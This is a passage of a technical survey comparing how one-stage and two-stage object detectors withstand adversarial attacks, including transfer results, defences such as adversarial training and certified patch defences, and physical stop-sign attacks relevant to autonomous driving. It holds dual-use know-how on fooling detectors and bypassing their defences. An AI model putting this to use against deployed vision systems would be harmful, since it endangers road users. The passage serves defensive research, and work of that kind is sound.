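| DPAttack, YOLOv3 | 45.0 | 22.68% | 14.8% |

The first error probably came from using YOLOv3's score of 52.8 as the starting score, since a drop from 52.8 to 45.0 is a loss of 14.77 percent. The next table gives percentage losses recalculated from the mAP scores. The EBAD and CAT attacks relabel objects and can combine several source models.

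| Attack | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| TOG, untargeted | 55.6 | 58.9 |
| TOG, removal | 30.8 | 39.2 |
| TOG, fabrication | 22.5 | 27.5 |
| DPAttack | 20.0 | 14.8 |
| DPatch | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| EBAD, computed on the target alone | 22.4 | 22.0 |
| EBAD, computed on both detectors | 22.5 | 19.7 |
| CAT, computed on both detectors | 16.7 | 16.1 |

Faster R-CNN lost a smaller share than YOLOv3 only under the three TOG attacks. DPAttack, the source of the claim, did more damage to Faster R-CNN than to YOLOv3, although its original test used YOLOv4. Even under the untargeted TOG attack, Faster R-CNN had lost more than YOLOv3 after one step (16.9 percent against 14.8 percent), but less after ten.

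The largest gap in favour of Faster R-CNN is 8 points, for TOG removal. But in earlier tests by Chow and colleagues, with the same number of steps and a tighter limit of 8/255, TOG removal reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP by 99.8 percent, compared with 31 percent in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues had rewritten TOG for different software and used a different dataset and backbone. The difference between the two studies' results for Faster R-CNN is therefore much larger than the difference between the two detectors.

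DPatch had little effect on either detector, probably because ten steps are far too few for it. Its original implementation used up to 200,000.

### When an attack works on one model and neglects the other

Faster R-CNN appears more robust than it is partly because some attacks hardly target it. In *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, Cai, Tan and Asif (2023) introduced EBAD, which adds up the losses of several source models to compute one perturbation, meant to give one chosen object in each image a specific false label.

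They found that YOLOv3's loss for this task was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's. If an attack simply adds the two, YOLOv3 determines almost every step. EBAD corrects this by giving model i the weight

α_i = (sum of all losses) / (N · L_i)

where N is the number of models and L_i is the loss of model i. With losses of 60 and 1, the weights are about 0.51 and 30.5, so each model contributes 30.5 to the total.

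The table shows how often the false label appeared on the chosen object, in percent, with a limit of 10/255. The test used 500 PASCAL VOC images with two to six objects each.

| How the attack combined the models | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses added without weights | 27.9 | 91.5 |
| Balanced weights | 71.1 | 85.7 |
| Faster R-CNN alone | 74.7 | – |

Balancing the losses reduced the gap from 64 points to 15 without changing the detectors, so the first row alone is weak evidence that Faster R-CNN is more than three times as hard to fool.

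This problem affects only attacks that combine models. When an attack targets a single detector and uses just the sign of the gradient, the size of the loss makes no difference. The TOG results therefore need another explanation, and the detectors' different backbones are an obvious candidate.

### Four detectors with the same backbone

Nguyen and colleagues also ran EBAD on seven detectors, generating perturbations from each one and testing them on all seven. Four of them had a ResNet-50 backbone: Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detectors RetinaNet and FCOS, and the transformer-based DETR. The shared backbone makes the comparison fairer, although the test used only 500 images. The table shows the percentage of mAP that each detector lost. The last row comes from a separate test with random noise of up to 10/255 on all 5,000 images.

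| Perturbation computed on | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | FCOS | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | **17.4** | 19.1 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| RetinaNet | 14.0 | **27.4** | 7.7 | 8.8 |
| FCOS | 10.0 | 10.5 | **18.3** | 7.2 |
| DETR | 9.0 | 11.3 | 6.9 | **8.0** |
| Random noise | 5.9 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 5.5 |

The bold figures are white-box results, where the source and target are the same model. Faster R-CNN lost 17.4 percent and FCOS 18.3, a difference of less than one point. The two one-stage detectors, FCOS and RetinaNet, differed by 9 points. The second stage seems to help a great deal when Faster R-CNN is compared with RetinaNet, but to make almost no difference when it is compared with FCOS.

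All the losses are fairly small because EBAD tries to relabel only one object per image. Even if it always succeeded, most detections in a busy image would stay the same.

DETR lost 8.0 percent under EBAD, but it lost 5.5 percent under random noise alone, so the small loss may mean that EBAD is a poor attack on DETR rather than that DETR is robust. The NumbOD attack, by contrast, nearly disabled Deformable DETR. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) argues that most existing attacks were built for convolutional detectors and transfer poorly to transformers, so it directly attacks the attention in DETR's encoder.

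### Do attacks cross between the designs?

The strongest transfer between any two of the seven detectors was from Faster R-CNN to RetinaNet, at 19.1 percent, followed by RetinaNet to Faster R-CNN, at 14.0 percent. Transfer between the one-stage detectors RetinaNet and FCOS was weaker in both directions. One likely reason is that RetinaNet closely resembles the RPN in Faster R-CNN, and both use anchor boxes, which FCOS lacks.

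The full results include two more one-stage detectors, YOLOv3 with a Darknet-53 backbone and YOLOv3 with the smaller MobileNet. Perturbations transferred between Faster R-CNN and the four one-stage detectors caused an average loss of 9.7 percent, compared with 6.5 percent for those transferred between one-stage detectors. The difference in the number of stages therefore did not hinder transfer in this test, though Faster R-CNN was the only two-stage detector tested.

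Cai and colleagues tested transfer to a second two-stage detector, Libra R-CNN. When they computed the perturbation on Faster R-CNN alone, the false label appeared in 31.2 percent of images for Libra R-CNN. The rates for three one-stage detectors were 31.3 percent for RetinaNet, 29.8 for FoveaBox and 40.4 for FreeAnchor, so the perturbation worked about as well on them as on another two-stage detector. For DETR, the rate was only 10.6 percent.

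Attacks transferred better with more source models. With five (Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3, FCOS, Grid R-CNN and SSD) and up to five queries to the target to adjust the weights, the success rate rose to between 68 and 78 percent for the four convolutional detectors and to 53 percent for DETR.

In another test, Nguyen and colleagues applied EBAD's perturbations to 26 detectors. Three of these had the deeper ResNet-101 backbone, and none of the three had served as a source. The losses, in percent, were almost equal:

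| Sources of the perturbation | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 | 15.1 | 15.5 | 14.7 |
| YOLOv3 and GLIP | 12.2 | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3, SSD and FCOS | 23.3 | 23.1 | 24.3 |

This is the best available evidence on transfer, because the three detectors share a backbone and were tested on all 5,000 images. The largest difference in any row is 1.2 points, and no detector did best in more than two rows.

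These results support a weaker form of Liu and colleagues' claim that DPatch transfers between two-stage and one-stage detectors. The original claim relied on invalid pixel values. EBAD used valid images, but the target detector kept much of its accuracy. Transfer also depends on the loss function, as shown by the faint background patches, which barely transferred between the two designs.

### Why white-box and black-box rankings differ

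A detector that is easy to attack with full knowledge of it can be hard to attack when the attacker knows less. The next table gives the losses for all seven detectors, in percent. GLIP detects objects from text descriptions.

| Detector | Backbone | White-box loss | Average black-box loss | Loss from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | MobileNet | 43.4 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 27.4 | 11.1 | 5.8 |
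| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 22.8 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 18.3 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 17.4 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| GLIP | Swin-T | 14.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 5.5 |

YOLOv3 with MobileNet had the highest white-box loss and the lowest black-box loss. Faster R-CNN was the third best of the seven detectors in the white-box test but the second worst in the black-box test. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.18, so a detector's rank in one test is almost useless for predicting its rank in the other.

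White-box and black-box tests measure different things. A white-box attack uses the target's own gradient, so its success depends on how useful that gradient is. Success in a black-box attack also depends on how similar the target is to the other model whose gradient the attack uses.

The choice of source detectors affects the ranking. Each ResNet-50 detector was attacked with perturbations from three others that shared its backbone, while no source shared the MobileNet backbone of YOLOv3. RetinaNet lost an average of 13.6 percent to perturbations from the other ResNet-50 detectors and 8.6 percent to those from the rest. For Faster R-CNN, the averages were 11.0 and 8.9 percent. The difference was only about one point for FCOS and zero for DETR, so a shared backbone does not always help the attacker.

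General sensitivity to noise explains another part of the ranking. Faster R-CNN lost 5.9 percent under random noise, and YOLOv3 with MobileNet lost 2.4 percent. Subtracting these losses, as a rough correction, reduces the black-box loss from 10.0 to 4.1 percent for Faster R-CNN and from 4.4 to 2.0 percent for YOLOv3 with MobileNet.

### Physical attacks and ordinary disturbances

Outdoor tests are hard to compare because the light, shadows and camera angle change between them. In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using a driving simulator. They placed the patterns from 23 physical attacks on simulated vehicles, people and traffic signs, and tested 48 detectors on each attack under the same weather, lighting and camera positions. They also rendered the scenes without an attack and with random noise on the objects, and ran more than 8,000 evaluations.

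They classify 25 of the detectors as one-stage, 15 as two-stage and 8 as transformer-based. The selection is far broader than in the other studies, but the groups differ in more than the number of stages. Some of the "two-stage" entries, such as HRNet and ResNeSt, are names of backbones. An average over the group would therefore mix the effect of the second stage with the effects of unusual backbones.

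The benchmark also uses ready-made attack patterns. A pattern optimised against one detector is a white-box attack on that detector and a transfer attack on the other 47. To compare the designs fairly, researchers would need patterns from an equal number of one-stage and two-stage source models, or a new pattern for each detector.

The vehicle results use recall, which suits attacks that hide objects. But recall does not count phantom boxes, which are the errors a second stage would be most likely to prevent.

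*Suppress and Diversify* (August 2026) tested detectors on COCO-C, a version of COCO with corruptions such as noise and blur, and found no advantage for either design. With ResNet-50, Faster R-CNN's mAP, averaged over IoU thresholds, fell from 37.6 to 17.5 percent and RetinaNet's from 36.3 to 17.1. Both lost 53 percent of their score, as did Cascade R-CNN, which refines its boxes repeatedly. YOLOv8s lost 45 percent. Resistance to corruption doesn't imply resistance to attack, but these results give no sign that a second stage makes a detector more robust in general.

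### What else differs between the detectors

Other differences between detectors and tests can have a much larger effect than the number of stages. Each row below compares two cases with the same number of stages:

| What differs | Cases compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | YOLOv3 with MobileNet or Darknet-53, white-box EBAD | 43% or 23% of mAP lost |
| Age and training method | FCOS with ResNet-101 or the newer RTMDet-L, EBAD from four sources | 24% or 10% of mAP lost |
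| Attack version and test conditions | TOG removal on Faster R-CNN, by Chow or by Nguyen and colleagues | 99.8% or 31% of mAP lost |
| Weights in a joint attack | EBAD on Faster R-CNN, unweighted or balanced | 28% or 71% success |
| Input resolution | SSD300 or SSD512, TOG removal | 93% or 92% of mAP lost |

Most rows also involve more than one difference. RTMDet-L and FCOS, for example, have different backbones as well as different training methods. Resolution made little difference in the last row, but the attack was so strong that it left almost nothing to compare. Resolution could matter more with weaker attacks, because shrinking an image also shrinks its objects, and small objects are easier to attack.

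Training data may also contribute. Grounding DINO learned from images paired with text before training on COCO. With its larger backbone, it lost only 6 percent under the attack from four sources. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that newer detectors benefit from both their designs and their larger training sets, but their tests can't separate the two effects. *PBCAT* (2025) showed that one training method made Faster R-CNN, FCOS and a variant of DETR more robust without changing their designs.

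The available attacks don't suit both designs equally well either. Chow and colleagues point out that TOG works on both because it uses losses the two designs share. DAG and the attack on proposals by Li, Tian and colleagues depend on the RPN, and UEA uses the proposals to decide which features to distort. None of these three can attack SSD or YOLO directly, so researchers have to compute the perturbation on a two-stage detector and transfer it. This makes the one-stage target look more robust than it may be.

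### An experiment that would isolate the second stage

Measuring the effect of the second stage requires two detectors that are otherwise identical. The two-stage detectors built by Zhou and colleagues would be a good starting point because their first stage is a complete one-stage detector. A researcher could take the boxes from either the first or the second stage of the same trained network, so both versions would have the same backbone, weights, resolution and training data.

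Training with a second stage might also change the features in the backbone, so the researcher should train the one-stage version separately as well. The researcher should also repeat each training run with different random starting weights, because a difference of one or two points between single runs could be due to chance.

The researcher should target each version's final output and continue the attack until further steps no longer increase the damage. For the two-stage version, the researcher should try losses on the first stage, the second and both, and count the most damaging one. A limit as high as 8/255 may reduce both versions' accuracy to almost zero, so the test should start with much smaller changes and increase them gradually.

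A comparison of the two designs needs separate scores for removed objects, invented objects, changed labels and shifted boxes. If the argument about two filters is right, the second stage should reduce the number of invented objects but do little to prevent removals, and an overall mAP could hide both effects. For the black-box test, the perturbations should come from equal numbers of one-stage and two-stage models, and the two groups should have a similar mix of backbones.

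Testing two more versions could show which part of the second stage matters. One would select candidate boxes but classify each from a single cell, without pooling. The other would pool features for every box without selecting any first. If the pooling explanation for DPAttack is correct, both versions with pooling should resist thin lines across an object better than the versions without it.

RF-DETR would allow a quicker partial test, because an engineer can remove its decoder layers without retraining. Attacking the same weights with and without these layers would show whether refining the candidates makes a transformer-based detector harder to fool.

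## Do defences depend on the design?

Most defences for object detectors can protect both one-stage and two-stage models, although some need changes first. A defence can act on training, the backbone, the detection head (the layers that turn features into classes and boxes), the input image or the output. When researchers gave three different designs the same robust backbone, all three resisted attacks about equally well. A more serious weakness is that many defences fail against an attacker who knows about them.

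### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which Underload uses against delay attacks, can also protect a detector's accuracy. For weights θ, an image x with hand-drawn labels y, a perturbation δ and a loss L, the objective is

min over θ of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with δ no larger than ε

The inner part is an attack, a search for the most harmful perturbation within the limit. The outer part is ordinary training on the attacked image.

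Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, compared the gradients of the two parts of L, the classification loss and the box loss, on a one-stage detector. The gradients partly agreed, so attacking either loss caused both wrong classes and displaced boxes. But they differed in size and often in direction. For example, raising one pixel value might increase the classification loss by 3 and lower the box loss by 2. An attack on the sum of the losses would raise the pixel value for a net gain of 1, even though this makes the boxes more accurate.

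Zhang and Wang therefore computed two attacked versions of each training image, one for each loss, and trained on the version with the higher total loss. The table gives mAP in percent for SSD on PASCAL VOC 2007, with a limit of 8/255:

| Attack used in training | No attack | Attack on classes | Attack on boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| On the sum of both losses | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
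| On classes only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
| On boxes only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| The more harmful of the two | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

The last method gave the best overall protection, but it reduced accuracy on clean images by a third. It also worked on YOLOv3 and two detectors derived from SSD. Zhang and Wang did not test any two-stage detectors.

### Balancing the classes

Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, dealt with a different imbalance. If a street scene contains many cars and one pedestrian, the cars dominate the loss, and the attack used in training may hardly affect the pedestrian. Their loss first averages within each class and then across classes:

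L = (1/C) Σ_c (1/n_c) Σ_j (l_cls + l_box)

C is the number of classes in the image, and n_c is the number of default boxes matched to class c. With 18 boxes on cars and 2 on a pedestrian, the pedestrian's share of the weight rises from 10 to 50 percent. Each loss term is also capped at 6 so that no single object can dominate.

They chose SSD because it is faster and because they consider two-stage detection closer to image classification. On COCO, a ten-step attack on the classes reduced an ordinary SSD's mAP to 3.0 percent. Their version of Zhang and Wang's method raised this to 13.0, and class weighting raised it to 14.2. On PASCAL VOC, class weighting did not help (22.4 percent, against 22.9 without it), probably because most of those images contain few classes. Clean mAP on COCO fell from 45.1 to 23.7.

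### Both methods under a stronger attack

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, suspected that earlier tests had been too easy. According to them, those tests used attack steps as large as the whole limit. They used 20 steps, each a quarter of the limit, and applied both training methods to Faster R-CNN as well. These are mAP figures on PASCAL VOC at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with an attack on the classes at 8/255:

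| Training | SSD, clean | SSD, attacked | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 1.3 | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| Plain adversarial training | 54.8 | 20.7 | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| More harmful of two attacks (2019) | 55.3 | 19.6 | 60.0 | 18.2 |
| Class weighting (2021) | 54.2 | 21.0 | 58.2 | 19.1 |

Both methods can also be applied to a two-stage detector. But neither beat plain adversarial training by more than 0.3 points, so the conflict between the two losses seems to matter less than the 2019 results suggested.

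RobustDet, a modified SSD from 2022, did far worse. It contains a small network that detects whether an image has been attacked and adjusts the detector's filters accordingly. Its developers had reported a score of 41.5 percent under attack, but in the new test it scored 0.7 percent, less than an SSD with no defence. Li and colleagues found that the small network detected only large perturbations, so an attack could get past it in small steps.

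### Starting from a robust backbone

All these methods began with a backbone pretrained on ordinary images. Li and colleagues instead used a ResNet-50 that had already gone through adversarial training on ImageNet, a large collection of images for classification. They then trained the whole detector adversarially, but changed the backbone's weights only a tenth as fast as usual. The table shows what each choice contributed for Faster R-CNN, under the same attack as before:

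| Backbone at the start | Learning rate of the backbone | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ordinary images | normal | 48.4 | 18.3 |
| From an ordinary trained detector | normal | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Adversarially pretrained | normal | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Adversarially pretrained | one tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| Adversarially pretrained | zero | 64.5 | 30.0 |

In the last row, the backbone learned nothing from the detection images, yet the detector reached 30.0 percent. Most of its robustness therefore came from the earlier training on classification. At the normal learning rate, most of this benefit disappeared, presumably because the new training overwrote it. Training with an ordinary backbone for much longer did not close the gap.

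Adversarial training can take about as long as ordinary training. Li and colleagues achieved this by using each gradient calculation twice, once to update the attack and once to update the weights. A conventional version that took 20 times as long scored 32.4 percent, only 0.2 points more. Adversarial pretraining takes three to four times as long as ordinary pretraining, but developers can download backbones that have already been trained this way.

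### How much does the head matter?

Li and colleagues then trained three designs on COCO with the same backbones: the two-stage Faster R-CNN, the one-stage FCOS and DN-DETR, a version of DETR that learns faster. With ordinary training, an attack on the classes at 4/255 reduced all three to below 2 percent. With the robust backbones and adversarial training, the results at an IoU threshold of 0.5 were:

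| Detector | Backbone | Clean | Attack on classes | Attack on boxes | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 49.3 | 25.5 | 40.5 | 29.3 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 46.6 | 25.2 | 44.4 | 24.0 |
| DN-DETR | ResNet-50 | 49.1 | 27.7 | 43.8 | 27.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | ConvNeXt-T | 55.4 | 32.4 | 46.4 | 35.9 |
| FCOS | ConvNeXt-T | 53.8 | 31.7 | 50.8 | 30.4 |
| DN-DETR | ConvNeXt-T | 52.0 | 32.0 | 47.4 | 30.9 |

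A fair comparison uses the most damaging attack on each detector. With a ResNet-50 backbone, Faster R-CNN kept 25.5 of its 49.3 points under that attack and FCOS kept 24.0 of its 46.6. Both kept 52 percent, so the second stage gave no visible advantage. Switching to ConvNeXt-T, a newer backbone of similar size, raised the score under the most damaging attack by 6.9 points for Faster R-CNN, 6.4 for FCOS and 3.5 for DN-DETR.

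Li and colleagues also moved computation from the head to the backbone by adding three blocks of layers to ConvNeXt-T and making the heads smaller. This cut the computation in Faster R-CNN's head from 118 billion to 64 billion operations per image. Under the attack on classes, Faster R-CNN's score rose from 32.4 to 33.3 percent and FCOS's from 31.7 to 33.3 percent, while their speeds hardly changed. The gains are small, but they show that a head that does much less computation need not make a detector easier to attack.

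Li and colleagues suggest that a perturbation's effect grows as it passes through the layers, so it is best to suppress the perturbation early. They tested this on an image classifier by applying adversarial training to only half of its layers. Accuracy under attack was 38.6 percent when they trained the early half this way and 9.9 percent for the late half.

These results concern faint changes to the whole image, and mAP can hide differences in phantom boxes. But Li and colleagues also looked at the types of error and found that the attacks mainly caused missed objects and false detections in the background for all three designs.

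### Training against patches

According to *LipSSD* (2026), adversarial training usually depends on a particular attack, perturbation limit and loss, so its protection may not extend to new attacks or other architectures. *LipSSD* builds a limit on the network's sensitivity into SSD itself.

*PBCAT* tries to defend against more attacks by training on patches combined with faint noise over the whole image. It puts a patch at a random position within each object's box, since a fixed position would help the detector locate the box. It then divides the patch into squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients. Faster R-CNN trained in this way reached an average precision of 60.2 percent against one kind of adversarial clothing, 29.7 points higher than the best previous defence, and 56.4 percent against another. Neither kind was used in training, and the attacks in these tests were designed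 to account for the defence.

*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* retrained YOLOv10 repeatedly, which made later versions withstand patches better than earlier ones. But against newly optimised patches, they were still less accurate than with a plain grey patch.

### Cleaning the input

A defence that cleans the image before detection can be used with either design because it leaves the detector unchanged. Examples include compressing the image, smoothing areas with sharp contrasts, and finding and masking suspicious patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared 11 patch defences on 11 detectors, using 94,000 attacked images. Attackers who knew the defence could bypass much of the protection. Defences that used complex or randomised models, or relied on properties common to all patches, resisted these attacks better.

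Some defences fail even when the attacker makes no attempt to evade them. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested SAC, which finds and removes patches, with a small YOLO model. SAC cut the success rate of a square patch on people from 58.7 to 12.4 percent, but made no difference to any of four attacks on stop signs. According to Wu and colleagues, SAC mainly suits square patches with fine, noisy patterns.

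### Changing the detector in every frame

AdROD, the defence that Wu and colleagues propose, uses randomness so that an attacker cannot know exactly which detector a patch will face. An additional network, called a hypernetwork, turns random numbers into small changes to the weights of an existing detector. If Θ is the weight matrix of one layer, the new weights are

Θ′ = Θ + BA

where B and A are two thin matrices. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, B and A together contain 8,000 numbers instead of a million, because AdROD makes them only four columns and four rows wide. Each new detector also receives its own version of the image, with the pixels shuffled inside blocks of 4 by 4. The hypernetwork learns from clean images alone, so it isn't tied to a particular attack.

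The first version, AdROD-I, runs ten such detectors on every frame. It looks for places where their objectness scores disagree, because a patch tends to hide an object from some detectors but not others. It then keeps the uncertain boxes with the most disagreement, even if their confidence is fairly low. AdROD-II saves time by starting the extra detectors only when a tracked object disappears abruptly and stays missing for three frames.

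In an outdoor test with a printed patch on a stop sign, the patch always fooled the unprotected YOLO model at distances of 4 to 8 metres. Averaged over all distances, it succeeded 2.5 percent of the time against YOLO with AdROD-I and 5.8 percent with AdROD-II. Against Faster R-CNN, it succeeded 63.5 percent of the time without a defence, 9.0 percent with AdROD-I and 7.1 percent with AdROD-II, using four extra detectors.

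AdROD-I needed changes before it could protect Faster R-CNN. The RPN discards weak boxes before classification, so the extra detectors produce lists of boxes that don't match one to one. Wu and colleagues therefore compared the objectness scores inside the RPN, where every anchor box has a score. AdROD-II needed no change because it tracks only the final detections.

Protecting every frame slows detection. AdROD-I took 13 times as long as YOLO alone, running at 5.4 frames per second on a Jetson AGX Xavier instead of 66.9. AdROD-II added 3 percent to the running time when there was no attack, and averaged 13.9 frames per second during one. On clean COCO images, AdROD-I lowered mAP from 56.2 to 54.1 percent.

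Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew everything about AdROD-I except the random numbers. On stop signs, the attackers' success rate rose from 19.5 to at most 25.7 percent. This small rise is encouraging, but the attack may have been weak. A patch optimised against ten generated detectors at once fooled even the unprotected YOLO only 22 to 33 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the simpler patch. A better optimisation method might do more damage. These tests used YOLO, so it is unknown how well Faster R-CNN with AdROD would resist such an attacker. AdROD also does not protect against phantom boxes.

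### Comparing two models

An output check can raise an alarm without changing the detector. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) compare a detector with an instance segmentation model, which also outlines each object. Two results match if they have the same class and their boxes overlap enough. With m matches, N_det objects from the detector and N_seg from the segmentation model, the consistency score works out as

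C = 2m / (N_det + N_seg)

If the detector reports 10 objects, the segmentation model reports 8, and 7 match, C is 14/18, or 0.78. The system raises an alarm when C falls below a threshold.

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 driving images, with perturbations of up to 16/255. The detectors were versions of Faster R-CNN, which is two-stage, and RetinaNet, which is one-stage. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random attacked image gets a lower score than a random clean one. The area was above 0.85 for every pair and reached 0.999 for the best.

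The best pairs were closely related models, such as Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN with the same type of backbone. The perturbation fooled both models but produced different false objects in each, so their results no longer matched.

In a separate comparison, one of the best pairs detected 99.9 percent of the attacks. That figure is hard to interpret because Chen, Monteuuis and Petit do not give the false-alarm rate at that threshold. At the 20 frames per second they measured, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would mean 12 false alarms a minute. The two models together take up 350 megabytes, but a vehicle that already runs a segmentation model would need little extra computation.

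They also designed an attack that fools both models while making their outputs agree. On one pair, the average score was 0.91 for clean images and 0.10 when the attack targeted only the detector. The new attack raised it to 0.52, but the area under the curve was still 0.95. Based on the accuracy figures, this pair is RetinaNet and Mask R-CNN, so the result may not hold for Faster R-CNN. The check only warns of an attack and doesn't restore the missing objects.

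### Certified defences against patches

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack of a specified kind can succeed on a given object, even if the attacker knows the defence. *DetectorGuard* (2021) gave the first such guarantee against patches that hide objects, by adapting robust image classifiers to detection. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022) report in *ObjectSeeker* that DetectorGuard's guarantee applied to only about 30 percent of objects on PASCAL VOC and 10 percent on COCO, even when the patch covered only 1 percent of the image and was far from the object.

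ObjectSeeker draws several horizontal and vertical lines across the image. For each line, it blanks out each side in turn and runs the detector on the other. If a line doesn't cross the patch, one of the two masked images doesn't contain the patch, and the detector can find any object that is still sufficiently visible there. ObjectSeeker then removes duplicate boxes and adds the rest to the normal output. With k lines in each direction, the detector processes 4k masked images as well as the original.

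Xiang and colleagues' method treats the detector as a closed box, so it doesn't depend on the detector's design. They used it with the one-stage YOLOR and the two-stage Mask R-CNN. It certified two to six times as many objects as DetectorGuard and reduced performance on clean images by about 1 percent.

The guarantee is narrower than it may sound. It assumes a single patch, and it promises only that some box of the correct class will cover a set share of the object:

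share covered = overlap of the two boxes ÷ area of the object's true box

A box around the left third of a car covers a 0.33 share of the car. Unlike IoU, this measure does not penalise a box for being too large. The proof does not cover phantom boxes. The procedure also needs hand-drawn boxes, so it can show what proportion of a test set is safe from such patches, but it can't certify a particular pedestrian on the road.

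Attacks can still hide objects that have no certificate. In tests by Wu and colleagues, ObjectSeeker was less effective when patches overlapped the object, and one patch attack on cars succeeded 91.3 percent of the time with or without it. ObjectSeeker took 96.6 times as long as the detector alone. With the same slowdown, the Jetson that runs YOLO at 66.9 frames per second would take about 1.4 seconds per image.

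## What does this mean for autonomous driving?

The detector's output passes through tracking and planning before a car brakes or steers, so an attack that fools the detector doesn't necessarily cause an accident. Most laboratory attacks on traffic signs failed when researchers tried them on commercial cars. Attacks designed to account for the tracker were much more effective, but mainly in simulation. Few of these tests compared one-stage and two-stage detectors, and those that did found no consistent difference.

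### From milliseconds to metres

A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres per second, so a delay of 100 ms costs 1.4 metres. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road, and the car would stop just in time by braking at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. If it starts braking t seconds late, it hits the pedestrian at

v = √(2 × 7 × 13.9t) metres per second

for delays of up to about a second. The table applies this formula to timings from earlier sections:

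| Cause of the delay | Added time | Added distance | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| RF-DETR 2x-large instead of nano, on a T4 | 15 ms | 0.2 m | 6 km/h |
| Groundswell attack on YOLOv5s, RTX 3090 | 26 ms | 0.4 m | 8 km/h |
| Faster R-CNN instead of SSD300, older hardware | 121 ms | 1.7 m | 17 km/h |
| Overload attack on YOLOv5s, Jetson NX | 201 ms | 2.8 m | 23 km/h |

The choice of detector mattered a great deal with the hardware of 2015 but matters much less now. Accuracy at long range can be more important than speed. Recognising the pedestrian 10 metres earlier gains more distance than the car travels during any delay in the table, so shrinking the image to save time, as SSD300 does, can be counterproductive.

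### Which errors matter most?

A missed pedestrian is usually the most dangerous error, because the car may not brake at all. Detecting an obstacle that isn't there can cause an emergency stop and a collision from behind. Until a late result arrives, the effect is the same as missing the object. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* notes that a one-second delay in detecting a pedestrian can be too long, depending on how far ahead the car plans and what it does when a result is overdue.

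mAP doesn't reflect these differences, since it gives no extra weight to a pedestrian in the car's path. By the argument about two filters, a second stage would also help least against the most dangerous error, a missed pedestrian.

### The stop-sign experiments

Early attempts to hide stop signs from detectors failed. In 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* reported that altered signs that fooled an image classifier did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN. The classifier received images already cropped to the sign, while a detector has to find the sign in the full image.

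A year later, in *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) succeeded against Faster R-CNN, using full knowledge of the model. They averaged the second stage's classification loss over all region proposals and over many simulated sizes, rotations and backgrounds. The pruning of proposals has no usable gradient, so at each iteration they reran the RPN and treated its proposals as fixed while they changed the stop sign. They altered only the sign's red area, which left the word "STOP" readable.

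Chen and colleagues printed three signs and photographed each indoors from 15 positions, at distances of 1.5 to 12 metres and angles of 0 to 60 degrees:

| What the sign was designed to cause | Intended label | Any result other than "stop sign" |
|---|---|---|
| Detection as a person | 87% | 93% |
| Detection as a sports ball | 40% | 93% |
| Any error | – | 73% |

All three signs failed at 60 degrees, because the optimisation had not simulated the distortion at steep angles. Fainter versions of the signs also did much worse.

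In a car park, Chen and colleagues then drove towards each altered sign from about 60 metres away, at 8 to 24 km/h, with a real stop sign beside it. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame, but it labelled an altered sign as a stop sign in just one of 1,217 frames. Two of the altered signs were designed to make the detector give a different label, but in 59 percent of their frames it detected no object there.

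The signs transferred unpredictably to other models. The table shows in how many of the 15 indoor photographs each model still detected a stop sign:

| Detector | "Person" sign | "Sports ball" sign | "Any error" sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-ResNet | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| SSD, MobileNet | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| SSD, Inception | 11 | 14 | 15 |

One SSD model and one Faster R-CNN model almost always missed the "person" sign, while the other model of each design usually detected it. The number of stages therefore did not predict whether the attack would transfer.

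Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, started from the one-stage YOLOv2. Their loss was the highest stop-sign probability in any of its boxes, so the optimisation always worked on the box most likely to reveal the sign. They tested a poster covering the whole sign and a pair of stickers, and filmed each from 9 metres away until the sign left the picture. They then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to measure transfer. The table gives the percentage of frames without a detected stop sign:

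| Attack | YOLOv2, indoors | YOLOv2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6 | 72.5 | 85.9 | 40.2 |
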